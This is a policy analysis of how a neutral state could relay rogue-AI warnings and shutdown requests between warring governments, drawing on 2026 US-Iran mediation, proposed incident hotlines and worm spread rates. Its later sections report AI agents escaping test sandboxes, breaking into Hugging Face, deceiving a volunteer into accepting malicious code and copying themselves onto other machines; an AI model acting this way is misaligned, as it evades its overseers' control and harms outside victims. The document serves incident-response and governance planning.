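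Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, and its foreign minister telephoned Iran's president and Araghchi. Turkey, Egypt and Qatar made calls too. But Iranian and Pakistani officials credited China with breaking the deadlock. China, which buys more Iranian oil than any other country, told Iran that this might be its only chance. Shortly after 5 p.m. Munir told Trump that Iran had accepted Pakistan's proposal, and at 6:32 p.m. Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. Some accounts date the ceasefire to 8 April because it was already the next day in Iran.

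Rescuing the ceasefire took a country that Iran could not easily risk offending. Relaying messages faithfully would not have been enough, because that morning one side was sending a threat and the other had stopped sending messages.

### Did the ceasefire cover Lebanon?

At 7:50 p.m. Sharif announced that the ceasefire applied "everywhere including Lebanon", where Israel was fighting the Iran-backed armed group Hezbollah. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it did not cover Lebanon. The next morning Trump called the fighting there a "separate skirmish", and Israel bombed Lebanon more heavily than at any time since the war began. Iran accused the United States of breaking the agreement and again stopped ships from using the strait.

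Munir may have described the terms badly, Trump may have agreed without settling the point, or Washington may have changed its position after Israel objected. There was no published text to check. Algeria had avoided this problem in 1981 by issuing one declaration that both governments accepted. A shutdown request would need to define its scope as carefully, because two governments could agree to switch off "all affected systems" and later dispute whether that included an ally's computers.

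Translation caused further confusion. Iran published several versions of its ten-point plan, and the Persian and English texts did not match. In 1945, by contrast, Japan had made clear that only the English version of its note was official. On 7 April Trump called an Iranian ten-point proposal a workable basis for negotiation. The next day his press secretary said he had thrown a ten-point proposal in the garbage. Pager and colleagues describe the rejected proposal as a separate one, so the two statements may have concerned different documents.

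The two governments also disputed whether they were talking. On 23 March Trump said the United States had been speaking to "a top person" in Iran. An Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards denied any negotiations, and the foreign ministry said it was only reviewing proposals that mediators had delivered. When Trump said on 1 April that Iran had asked for a ceasefire, the ministry called this "false and baseless".

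Such denials can be literally true, because reading a message from a mediator is not quite the same as negotiating. They also protect officials from rivals at home, but they confuse other people. If a government publicly denied having received a shutdown request, its own engineers might well doubt an order to carry it out.

Pakistani mediators say they had more success the following night, 8–9 April, when they talked Iran out of an imminent strike in retaliation for Israel's attacks on Lebanon. Pakistan had an interest in telling this story, and a strike that never happened leaves little evidence. Still, the story is plausible. A diplomat told Ahmed and colleagues that Qatari mediators had similarly persuaded Iran in June not to answer an Israeli attack on Beirut.

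### From Islamabad to Bürgenstock

On 11 and 12 April, Vice President JD Vance met an Iranian delegation in Islamabad, Pakistan, for the highest-level talks between the two countries since 1979. The talks began indirectly, continued face to face and ended after 21 hours without an agreement. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

Pakistan soon had critics on both sides. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman called it "not a suitable intermediary", saying it always considered Trump's interests. US Senator Lindsey Graham distrusted it because of reports that it had sheltered an Iranian military aircraft. These opposite complaints may mean that Pakistan was reasonably even-handed, or only that each side wanted more from it.

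In early May the White House sent Iran a private message before starting a new naval operation in the strait, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026). Iran retaliated anyway. Advance notice had helped contain the attack on Al Udeid in 2025, but that was a single strike that Iran intended to be limited. The operation in the strait was meant to take away Iran's main source of leverage.

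Qatar joined the mediation in mid-May, after both governments asked it to help. Its officials travelled quietly to Tehran. Egypt's intelligence chief opened a separate line to Ahmad Vahidi, the head of the Revolutionary Guards, who was in touch with the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Khamenei, who had the final say, had been in deep hiding since the war began, so a message that reached Tehran quickly might still take much longer to reach him. On 7 June Pakistan's interior minister was in Tehran with a message for Khamenei when Israel bombed Beirut. Iran fired missiles at Israel, and the United States and Iran exchanged strikes for several days.

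Trump threatened a much heavier attack on 11 June. Qatar's emir phoned to say that a deal was close, and Trump called the attack off. On 17 June the two presidents remotely signed what became known as the Islamabad Memorandum, although Xinhua's *Iran says exchange of messages with U.S. continues through mediators* (2026) gives the date as 18 June. Iran was to reopen the strait, the United States was to lift its blockade, and the two had 60 days to negotiate a broader agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. This time the text included a pledge to ensure Lebanon's sovereignty and territorial integrity, but the parties still disagreed about what that required. Iran took it to mean that Israel must withdraw, which Israel refused to do.

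American and Iranian negotiators met again from 21 June at Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort, two days late because of fighting in Lebanon. The Iranians briefly stopped the talks over a message from Trump that they considered insulting. A diplomat nevertheless described the mood as "quite positive", with the delegations drinking coffee together in the breaks.

### July, and a slower exchange in November

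The memorandum held for about three weeks. Fighting resumed on 8 July, or 9 July according to the mediators. Choukeir and Abouhassira (2026) reported in *US and Iran attack infrastructure, raising fears of escalation* that on 17 July the United States struck Iranian bridges, and Iran hit a power and desalination plant in Kuwait. The next day, AFP called the deal "now-abandoned" in *Iran threatens 'unforgettable lessons', as two US troops killed* (2026).

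The intermediaries kept working during the bombing. Pakistan and Qatar jointly proposed that the United States and Iran return to the positions they held before 9 July, and both governments replied. The joint proposal made Washington and Tehran less likely to receive two different versions of it. On 26 July Pakistani officials said the exchange of messages had intensified after Trump paused the nightly strikes, which had lasted two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast diplomacy intensifies after US, Iran halt attacks*.

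By early August the two governments were again giving conflicting accounts of their negotiations, and they had not met directly since Bürgenstock (Vujanovic, *Behind the denials*, 2026). In late November Araghchi said that Qatari and Pakistani mediators were still passing on ideas and suggestions (APA, *Iran’s FM*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to Pakistan agreed but said the exchange had slowed (TRT Haber, *İran'ın Pakistan Büyükelçisi*). On 6 December the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Pakistan and Qatar were seeking a quick deal.

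### Why Switzerland had a smaller part

By 2026 the two governments had at least five intermediaries, with access to different people:

| Intermediary | Known contacts or methods | Main period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The American and Iranian governments, under its mandate | Throughout, without an embassy in Tehran from 11 March to late April |
| Pakistan | Munir to Trump; ministers to Iran's president and foreign minister; a secure relay system | From March |
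| China | Officials to their Iranian counterparts | April |
| Qatar | The emir to Trump; officials travelling to Tehran | From mid-May |
| Egypt | Its intelligence chief to the head of the Revolutionary Guards | Spring |

The closure of the Swiss embassy only partly explains Switzerland's smaller role. The historian Sacha Zala described the Swiss to the Basler Zeitung (2025) as reserved messengers who do not want to mediate. Carrying messages was enough in January 2020, because each government had already decided what it wanted to say. In 2026 Washington and Tehran needed someone to draft terms and press them to accept, and Switzerland had little leverage over them.

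Personal access to Trump also mattered. Baker and colleagues write that he dislikes middlemen and was annoyed in 2020 when France and Japan offered to mediate. But he took calls from Munir and the emir, and later said of the April ceasefire that "we did it as a favor to Pakistan". He would probably not have done the same for a Swiss ambassador relaying messages by fax.

Welti (2026), in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, argues that Pakistan was not enough as an intermediary. Philippe Welti, who once represented American interests in Tehran and now runs a consultancy offering retired ambassadors' expertise, points out that Pakistan bombed Iranian territory in January 2024 and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. Switzerland has done nothing comparable. Yet Iran and the United States both used Pakistan when they wanted a deal, despite its past. Russia made a similar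 choice in 2022, when it dealt with Turkey but not with Switzerland.

Having several channels kept contact going when one failed. It also made the parties more likely to hear different things, and a government that disliked one mediator's answer could try another.

### Go-betweens under fire

Oman and Qatar had handled most of the earlier negotiations, but Iran attacked both, along with other Gulf countries, early in the war. Many of those countries host American forces, and Iran evidently cared more about that than about Oman and Qatar's record as mediators. Qatar said it would not mediate while Iran was attacking it. In June 2025 Qatar had mediated within hours of an Iranian attack, but that attack was a single salvo at an American base and caused no casualties.

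Qatar's refusal deprived Iran of an experienced intermediary for more than two months. That loss did not protect Qatar, perhaps because Iran could turn to Pakistan. A go-between is probably safest when both belligerents need it and neither can easily replace it. Spare channels make communication more reliable, but they may therefore leave each intermediary more exposed.

Travel was dangerous even when both governments wanted the travellers to arrive. On 11 June a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stranded on the runway in Tehran while the United States and Iran exchanged strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that an Iranian delegation returning from Islamabad made an emergency landing at Mashhad, in eastern Iran, after Israeli fighter jets entered the country's airspace. The delegates then travelled eight hours by land to Tehran. Israel was fighting in the war but was not part of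 the talks, so permission from Washington and Tehran was not enough to make the journey safe.

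## Existing channels for AI incidents and who could serve as a neutral relay

Iran and the United States had at least five go-betweens to choose from in 2026. States that want to warn each other about an AI system have far fewer options. The most prominent channel so far is a direct one between the United States and China.

### The American and Chinese channel

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China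 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

The two governments do not yet use the same name for the subject. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a channel for "AI-related incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but the governments will have to agree on terms before they can exchange precise warnings.

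After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding covers how each army uses its own systems, so it adds little to a channel for warnings about a system that no army controls.

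The US government has also limited what the talks can become. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' disagreement in November. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A relay that only carried warnings would probably face less of this opposition than a body that could order shutdowns.

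Britain has a broader plan, a "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, one of which would have AI developers report incidents quickly and be open about risks. A government might well learn of a rogue AI from such a report, but it would still need a way to tell an enemy.

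### Proposals for faster warnings

Several proposals borrow from the Cold War. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests AI versions of the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow and of a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. He recounts that before the hotline, the Soviet embassy gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an AI system from a third country is gathering resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

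In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest a channel between the US State Department, with help from the government centre that tests AI models, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator. The channel would be voluntary and would carry technical facts, and officials would exchange routine messages to keep it working. Incidents that were clearly one state's attack on the other would go through other channels. That exclusion makes sense in peacetime, but in a war each side would suspect the other of causing almost any failure, so few warnings might qualify.

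Other authors want standing institutions. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular talks modelled on an existing maritime arrangement between the two countries' armed forces. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls for national AI safety institutes, including those of Singapore and China, to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. Somani and colleagues focus on preparation, recommending mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, containment measures that developers can use quickly, and better international coordination.

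*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies eight criteria in sequence to decide whether an incident should go to other governments. A developer's loss of control over an AI system triggers escalation at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm, much as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The paper leaves out intent because officials can rarely establish it early. Under this rule, state A could send its warning before it knew whether anyone was directing the system.

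However, an incident must pass a check on scope before it reaches the loss-of-control test. The framework adds no exemptions of its own, but it defers to existing rules, many of which exempt military systems. In a trial on ten incidents, it discarded a case involving Israeli military targeting software. In the hypothetical, one of the infected data centres handles supplies for B's army, so the framework might discard the most urgent part of A's warning.

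The hotline and dialogue proposals assume direct contact between governments at peace. The institute network, the RAND recommendations and the escalation criteria involve more parties, but they still depend on governments being willing to cooperate. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by a humanitarian worker, comes closer to the wartime problem by asking who would keep channels open between governments if normal lines were compromised. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), also runs CATALINK, a project to build a crisis communications system that is hard to knock out. Such a system could keep a line open, but enemies would still have to be willing to use it.

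None of these proposals sets out how a neutral state would carry AI warnings between belligerents. Whether a neutral state could lawfully do so, which state it might be and what it would send have to be inferred from the wartime cases and general law.

### Would the law allow a relay?

International law permits a neutral relay but does not oblige anyone to act on the messages it carries. The 1907 Hague convention on settling disputes gives neutral states the right to offer good offices, without restricting the subject. Under Article 6, good offices have only the character of advice. A neutral state could therefore pass a shutdown request from one warring state to the other, which could lawfully ignore it. If the neutral state proposed its own shutdown time for both sides, it would be mediating, which the convention also allows.

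Only states have this right, so the ICRC, a UN office or a network of engineers would need some other basis. In practice, the consent of both warring states would be enough.

C would remain neutral if it passed on messages. Under another 1907 Hague convention, on neutrals in land war, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone lines, as long as any restrictions apply equally to both. A relay open to both sides seems similar. C's claim to neutrality would be weaker if its own engineers found the infected machines in B and told only A, because B could reasonably call that military intelligence.

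The Geneva Conventions also allow belligerents to make special agreements on any matter they think suitable, as long as these do not leave protected people worse off. A and B could appoint a relay this way, or by an ordinary agreement, since states can still make agreements with each other while at war. Any agreement to shut down machines would have to take into account who depended on them. If a data centre in B kept a military hospital running, the agreement should exempt the systems the hospital used or allow time to replace them.

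The ICRC's position is harder to judge, because its right of initiative under the Conventions is poorly suited to a military data centre. The statutes of the Red Cross movement go further and let the ICRC take any humanitarian initiative that fits its role as a neutral intermediary. Its offer to inspect ships during the Cuban missile crisis is a precedent, because the ships carried no prisoners or wounded and the purpose was to prevent a nuclear war. On that reasoning, danger to people could justify an initiative wherever the machines are.

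Even so, the ICRC would probably hesitate to ask an army to turn off its supply system. If the army suspected a trick, ICRC delegates could lose their access to prisoners. The organisation might agree to pass on a claim that a rogue AI had been detected and leave it to a state to request the shutdown.

### Who could do it

| Candidate | Acceptability | Technical skill | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Long record, but Russia and North Korea have objected to its sanctions | Runs its own encrypted diplomatic network | Many embassies, though it had to close the one in Tehran twice |
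| A Gulf state, such as the Emirates or Qatar | Useful to both sides in two current conflicts | Money and large data centres, but little record in this work | Direct access to leaders; exposed to attack |
| Singapore | Good relations with Washington and Beijing; poorer with Moscow | Strong, with its own AI safety institute | Few embassies |
| ICRC | Widely accepted for humanitarian work | Limited | Delegates in many war zones, if governments admit them |
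| A UN body | Nearly every state is a member, but Washington dislikes global AI governance | Would have to borrow experts | Nearly every state has a mission in New York |
| Computer emergency teams | Engineers may trust each other more than their governments do | The best of the six | Teams in most countries, but politics can cut them off |

Computer emergency teams handle cyberattacks and serious faults, and many countries have a national one. Their engineers would be the quickest to understand a claim that a rogue AI had been detected, and might know whom to call at a data centre. But the largest international network of these teams, FIRST, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members a month after the invasion of Ukraine. A government could also forbid its team to talk to the enemy's. These teams would be better suited to receiving warnings than to relaying them.

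Warring states usually keep their missions to the United Nations in New York open, so a UN official can reach both ambassadors on the same afternoon. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office could develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. The office could keep the forms and contact lists even if a belligerent refused to let it carry the messages.

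Singapore seems the most natural relay in a war between the United States and China, but American warships and aircraft use its bases, so it could come under attack as Qatar did. Singapore also imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, so Moscow might object to Singapore as it did to Switzerland. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain has offered itself as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement. Britain has plenty of technical skill, but few of America's enemies would regard it as neutral.

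A relay needs less technical skill than an inspector, since B's own engineers would search the machines. The relay mainly has to deliver the text unaltered to someone who can act on it, and to notice if part of it is missing.

Acceptability matters more, and it is hard to predict. Russia preferred Turkey to Switzerland, and Iran stopped relying on Oman and turned to Pakistan. Creating one permanent relay for every war would therefore be unwise. Each state could instead deposit a long list of acceptable relays in peacetime and update it every year. The 1977 Protocol uses lists in a similar way to find protecting powers, but only after a war has begun. Each belligerent could also choose its own neutral, as in Korea, and both neutrals would carry the same text.

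Besides agreeing on a relay, governments could share how they would respond to a warning. Mengesha suggests that organisations exchange their "if-then" plans in advance, so that others know which signals would lead them to act and how they would decide. If A knew what evidence B required before disconnecting a data centre, A could include that evidence in its first message.

### A model message

The best historical models are the hospital-ship notices of the Falklands War. Elmgren and Koh list three existing sources for an AI incident form, including the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A wartime message also needs fields that a peacetime form can leave out, mainly about intentions and military safeguards.

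A's message to B, sent through C, might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | A-1, sent on 14 March at 09:00 UTC. Replaces no earlier message. |
| Sender and recipients | From the government of A. For B's foreign ministry and B's national computer emergency team, both at once. |
| Official text | English. Translations are for convenience only. |
| Type | Detection claim and shutdown request. |
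| What A found | Copies of an AI model in a government data centre. Nobody in A installed them. New copies arrived over the network after staff deleted the first ones. |
| How to recognise it | File fingerprints, network addresses and a description of the traffic, all as plain text. No files attached. |
| Location in B | Twelve machines at three sites, listed by network address. A obtained the addresses from traffic reaching its own machines. |
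| Who controls it | A has found no operator. A's armed forces and intelligence services state that it is not theirs. A does not accuse B. |
| Confidence | High that copies are running on the twelve machines. Moderate that nobody is directing them. |
| Request | At 18:00 UTC, disconnect the twelve machines from every network, then turn off their power. Keep the disks and logs. This request covers no other machines. |
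| What A will do | Do the same to its own infected machines at 18:00 UTC. |
| Military undertaking | A will not attack the three sites, or the forces they supply, from 17:00 UTC today until 18:00 UTC tomorrow. |
| Reply | Confirm receipt at once. Name a technical contact by 11:00 UTC and answer the request by 16:00 UTC. |

A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. B can use it to search for copies without opening anything A has sent. The message also describes the traffic because the system might alter its own files, which would change their fingerprints.

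B would probably pay the most attention to the field on who controls the system. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack was a key need in shaping the international response. A should therefore state separately how sure it is that the system exists and how sure it is that nobody controls it, because B may believe the first claim and doubt the second.

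The request defines its terms in engineering language to avoid a dispute like the one over "subject to" in 1945. It also states what it does not cover, to avoid an argument like the one over Lebanon in April 2026.

Acknowledgements would follow in this order:

1. C confirms to A that it has the whole text, and repeats the reference number and length.
2. C delivers the text to both recipients in B and tells A the time of each delivery.
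3. B's duty officer confirms receipt. This commits B to nothing, so the officer needs no permission from above.
4. B's technical contact confirms that someone able to disconnect the machines has read the message.
5. B accepts, refuses, asks a question or proposes another time. C passes on the exact words and does not explain them.
6. After 18:00, each government states what it has switched off. C records these as the governments' own statements, which it has not checked.

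The third step comes from Ruhl's work on hotlines. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, report his idea of a text-only line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. The fourth step is just as important, because a foreign ministry can receive a warning many hours before an engineer sees it. C and B would also need to agree on codes beforehand to show that each message was genuine. Even then, a rogue AI might well spread faster than this timetable allows.

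### Would a direct hotline be enough?

A sceptic could argue that enemies who want to exchange AI warnings should simply install a direct line, because it would be faster and no third country would learn which of B's machines were infected. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War. Even in early 2026, shortly before the war, Iran's foreign minister could reach Trump's envoy by text message.

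But Washington's experience with Beijing suggests that a working hotline does not guarantee an answer. Freeman and McFarland recount that after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call on the military link. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on that link also require 48 hours' notice. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take risks. They add that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

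All of this happened in peacetime. In a war, a government would have more reason not to answer, and an attack might cut the line. If the two governments suspected that the AI had compromised the line, neither could rely on it.

A relay would solve some of these problems. B could receive a neutral ambassador without appearing to negotiate, and the ambassador could return to ask for an answer. A third government would also know when B had received the warning, which would make it harder for B to deny receiving it.

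A relay would not help if B's leaders ignored it, as North Korea mostly ignored the ICRC. Leaders can also receive a relayed warning and discount it, as Washington did in 1950. China let Washington know indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Its clearest warning came through India's ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, but American officials thought he was too friendly to China and discounted it. Freeman and McFarland fault Washington for not asking Beijing whether the warnings were serious.

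A government should try the direct line first if there is one. The neutral relay is for wars in which nobody answers, or in which the recipient wants confirmation from someone other than the enemy. The sender could also use both channels, with the same text and reference number, so that the recipient would know both messages were the same warning.

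## How fast a message can travel compared with a spreading AI

A's model message gives B nine hours between the warning and the shutdown. Whether that is quick enough depends on how fast the AI is copying itself and how long it had been spreading before A noticed.

### Five stages of delay

A message's latency is measured from when A sends it, but a rogue AI would already be spreading by then and would continue until somebody disconnected the machines. The full delay, from the start of the spread to the disconnection, has five stages.

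| Stage | What has to happen | Times from real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A notices the AI | Three days to about seven months, AI tests of 2026 |
| Decision | A's leaders agree to warn an enemy, and on the wording | 19 hours for the Allies to agree on their reply to Japan, 1945 |
| Transmission | The message reaches B's government | 19 hours through Switzerland, 1945; nearly 12 hours from Moscow to Washington, 1962; two minutes through Switzerland, 2020 |
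| Assessment | B decides whether to believe A and comply | More than two days for Japan to accept the Allied reply, 1945 |
| Action | B's operators carry out the decision | More than five hours for Iran to let the hostages leave once the money was in place, 1981 |

The figures for assessment and action reflect willingness as much as speed, since Iran could have released the hostages sooner.

Transmission alone took dangerously long in the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow received it at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, then had to translate it, encode it and cable it in sections. The last section reached the State Department after nine that evening. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with harsher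 terms. Because the diplomatic route was too slow, Khrushchev used the radio on 28 October to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government also agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its own leader. The link cut transmission to minutes, but leaders still needed time to decide what to send and whether to believe what they received.

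### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models being tested for hacking skills had entered outsiders' computer systems. A British government institute reported that agents in its tests had tried to attack and deceive outsiders, though the most serious attempts failed.

In the best-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep offline and mostly apart reached the internet, left one another messages and searched outside platforms for the answers to their exercises. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had detected part of the problem twice before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*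 (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, after the company's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, which the company had detected largely with its own AI. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection the next day.

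Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the main attack on 11 July to OpenAI's public admission on 21 July. The warning came too late to help, even between two friendly companies in peacetime. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity by the time the two teams connected.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which models had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic found all three on 24 July and notified the victims three days later. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January, in its first search and found it only in August.

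Other developers learned of their incidents in late July from Irregular, the supplier that ran the tests (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google waited until 18 September to confirm that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It had not thought public disclosure necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

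Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was much quicker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that targeted real people and organisations from 25 July, in one case using fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They briefed the national cyber security authorities that day, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI controlled the test machines and could stop them without anyone else's permission, but A would not have that control over machines in B.

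| Developer or tester | Activity began | It learned of the activity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | 9 July | 19 July | Ten days |
| Google | May | Late July | Two to three months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three cases | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | About seven months |

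These incidents are better evidence about detection than about spread. Anthropic's models did not try to copy themselves elsewhere, and OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. In a war, engineers would watch their networks more closely but also have many more attacks to sort through.

### How fast an AI could spread

The Slammer worm of 2003 gives a historical upper bound on how fast a program spreads. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, took about 37 minutes to double.

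Slammer spread fast because it was tiny. The whole program was 376 bytes, so it fitted into a single packet, which it could send without waiting for a reply. An AI model with 27 billion parameters, a modest size today, takes up about 54 gigabytes in a common format, more than 100 million times as much. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take about seven minutes, even if everything else were instant. The model also needs a computer with a powerful processor and a lot of memory, and most of the machines that Slammer infected would have been useless for running it.

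Researchers have been testing whether AI models can copy themselves. Earlier evaluations mostly tested separate skills and found models weak at planning and persistence. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole process and reported that some systems could already complete it. In *SOCK* (2025), a set of self-copying tasks in a controlled setting, eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. AISI still tests component skills in its RepliBench evaluation, reasoning that a model lacking any one of them probably cannot replicate on its own, though passing every test does not prove that a model can.

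In 2026 the American group Palisade Research had AI agents break into other computers and install working copies of themselves there. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and crossing borders was no harder than moving between nearby machines. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that shutting down one infected computer would therefore not be enough.

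The 81 per cent comes from a commercial model that had no access to its own files and installed an open model instead. An open model that copied itself succeeded about a third of the time. Each copy took roughly 50 minutes, according to *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast*, a TokenFeed news digest. If every copy kept up that pace, the number of copies would double in under an hour. But Palisade had supplied vulnerable machines, and a rogue AI would have to find its own. A doubling time of one hour is therefore close to the best laboratory result. One day or one week may be more realistic, though nobody has measured it outside a test.

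In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI escaping on its own. When B read A's warning, it would also have to consider whether criminals were using the AI.

An AI's behaviour might also spread without its files. The OpenAI agents picked up goals from one another's messages, and a message is as easy to send as Slammer was. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that personal agents connected by email and chat already have what a worm needs. Behaviour could spread this way much faster than a model can be copied, and a search for copied files would miss it.

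### What a delay costs

If the number of copies doubles every d hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of L hours. The table shows that factor for three delays. Ten minutes is about what a well-prepared link might achieve, twelve hours is roughly the time Khrushchev's letter took, and ten days is how long Hugging Face waited for OpenAI's admission.

| Delay | Doubling every hour | Doubling every day | Doubling every week |
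|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1.12 | 1.005 | 1.0007 |
| Twelve hours | 4,096 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Ten days | About 1.8 × 10^72 | 1,024 | 2.7 |

The largest figure is impossible, since it exceeds the number of atoms in the galaxy. Real growth levels off because the number of computers is limited. Moore and colleagues explain that a worm finds new victims easily at first, but later wastes more and more of its attempts on machines already infected or immune. Slammer also slowed its own spread by clogging the networks it used. An AI would reach its limit sooner, because fewer machines can run it.

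A standard formula for growth with a ceiling is:

copies after time t = K / (1 + (K/N − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here N is the number of copies at the start and K is the number of machines that the AI could take over. Suppose it starts on the twelve machines in A's message and could reach 10,000. With a doubling time of one hour, it would occupy about 8,300 after twelve hours, whereas unlimited growth would give 49,000. With a doubling time of one day, it would occupy about 5,500 after ten days. Growth levels off only once the AI has taken most of the machines it can reach, so the slowdown does little to help the defenders.

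The same formula can test A's timetable, which leaves nine hours between the message and the shutdown. If the twelve copies doubled hourly, there would be about 6,100 by the shutdown, and a request that named only twelve machines would be almost useless. If they doubled daily, there would be about 16, so B would miss four. If they doubled weekly, the list would still be nearly complete.

Governments may find it more useful to start from the growth they could tolerate. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doubling times, which is three hours and twenty minutes for a system that doubles hourly and more than three weeks for one that doubles weekly. If tenfold growth were the limit and the other stages took no time, even the Swiss relay of 1945, which took nineteen hours, would have been fast enough for a system that took six hours or more to double.

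### Which delays preparation could shorten

Transmission is the easiest stage to shorten. Standing contacts and agreed codes could cut it to minutes, as the Swiss fax did in 2020.

A government could also decide faster to send a warning if it authorised an official in advance to issue a detection claim without asking the cabinet. Only its leaders could promise not to attack during a shutdown, so A might send the technical warning first and the promise later. Even then, intelligence agencies would probably want time to consider what the warning would reveal about their methods.

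A government also has to hear about the problem from whoever found it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a proposed American law that would give developers seven days to report a dangerous incident to the Commerce Department. A system that doubled daily could grow 128-fold in that time.

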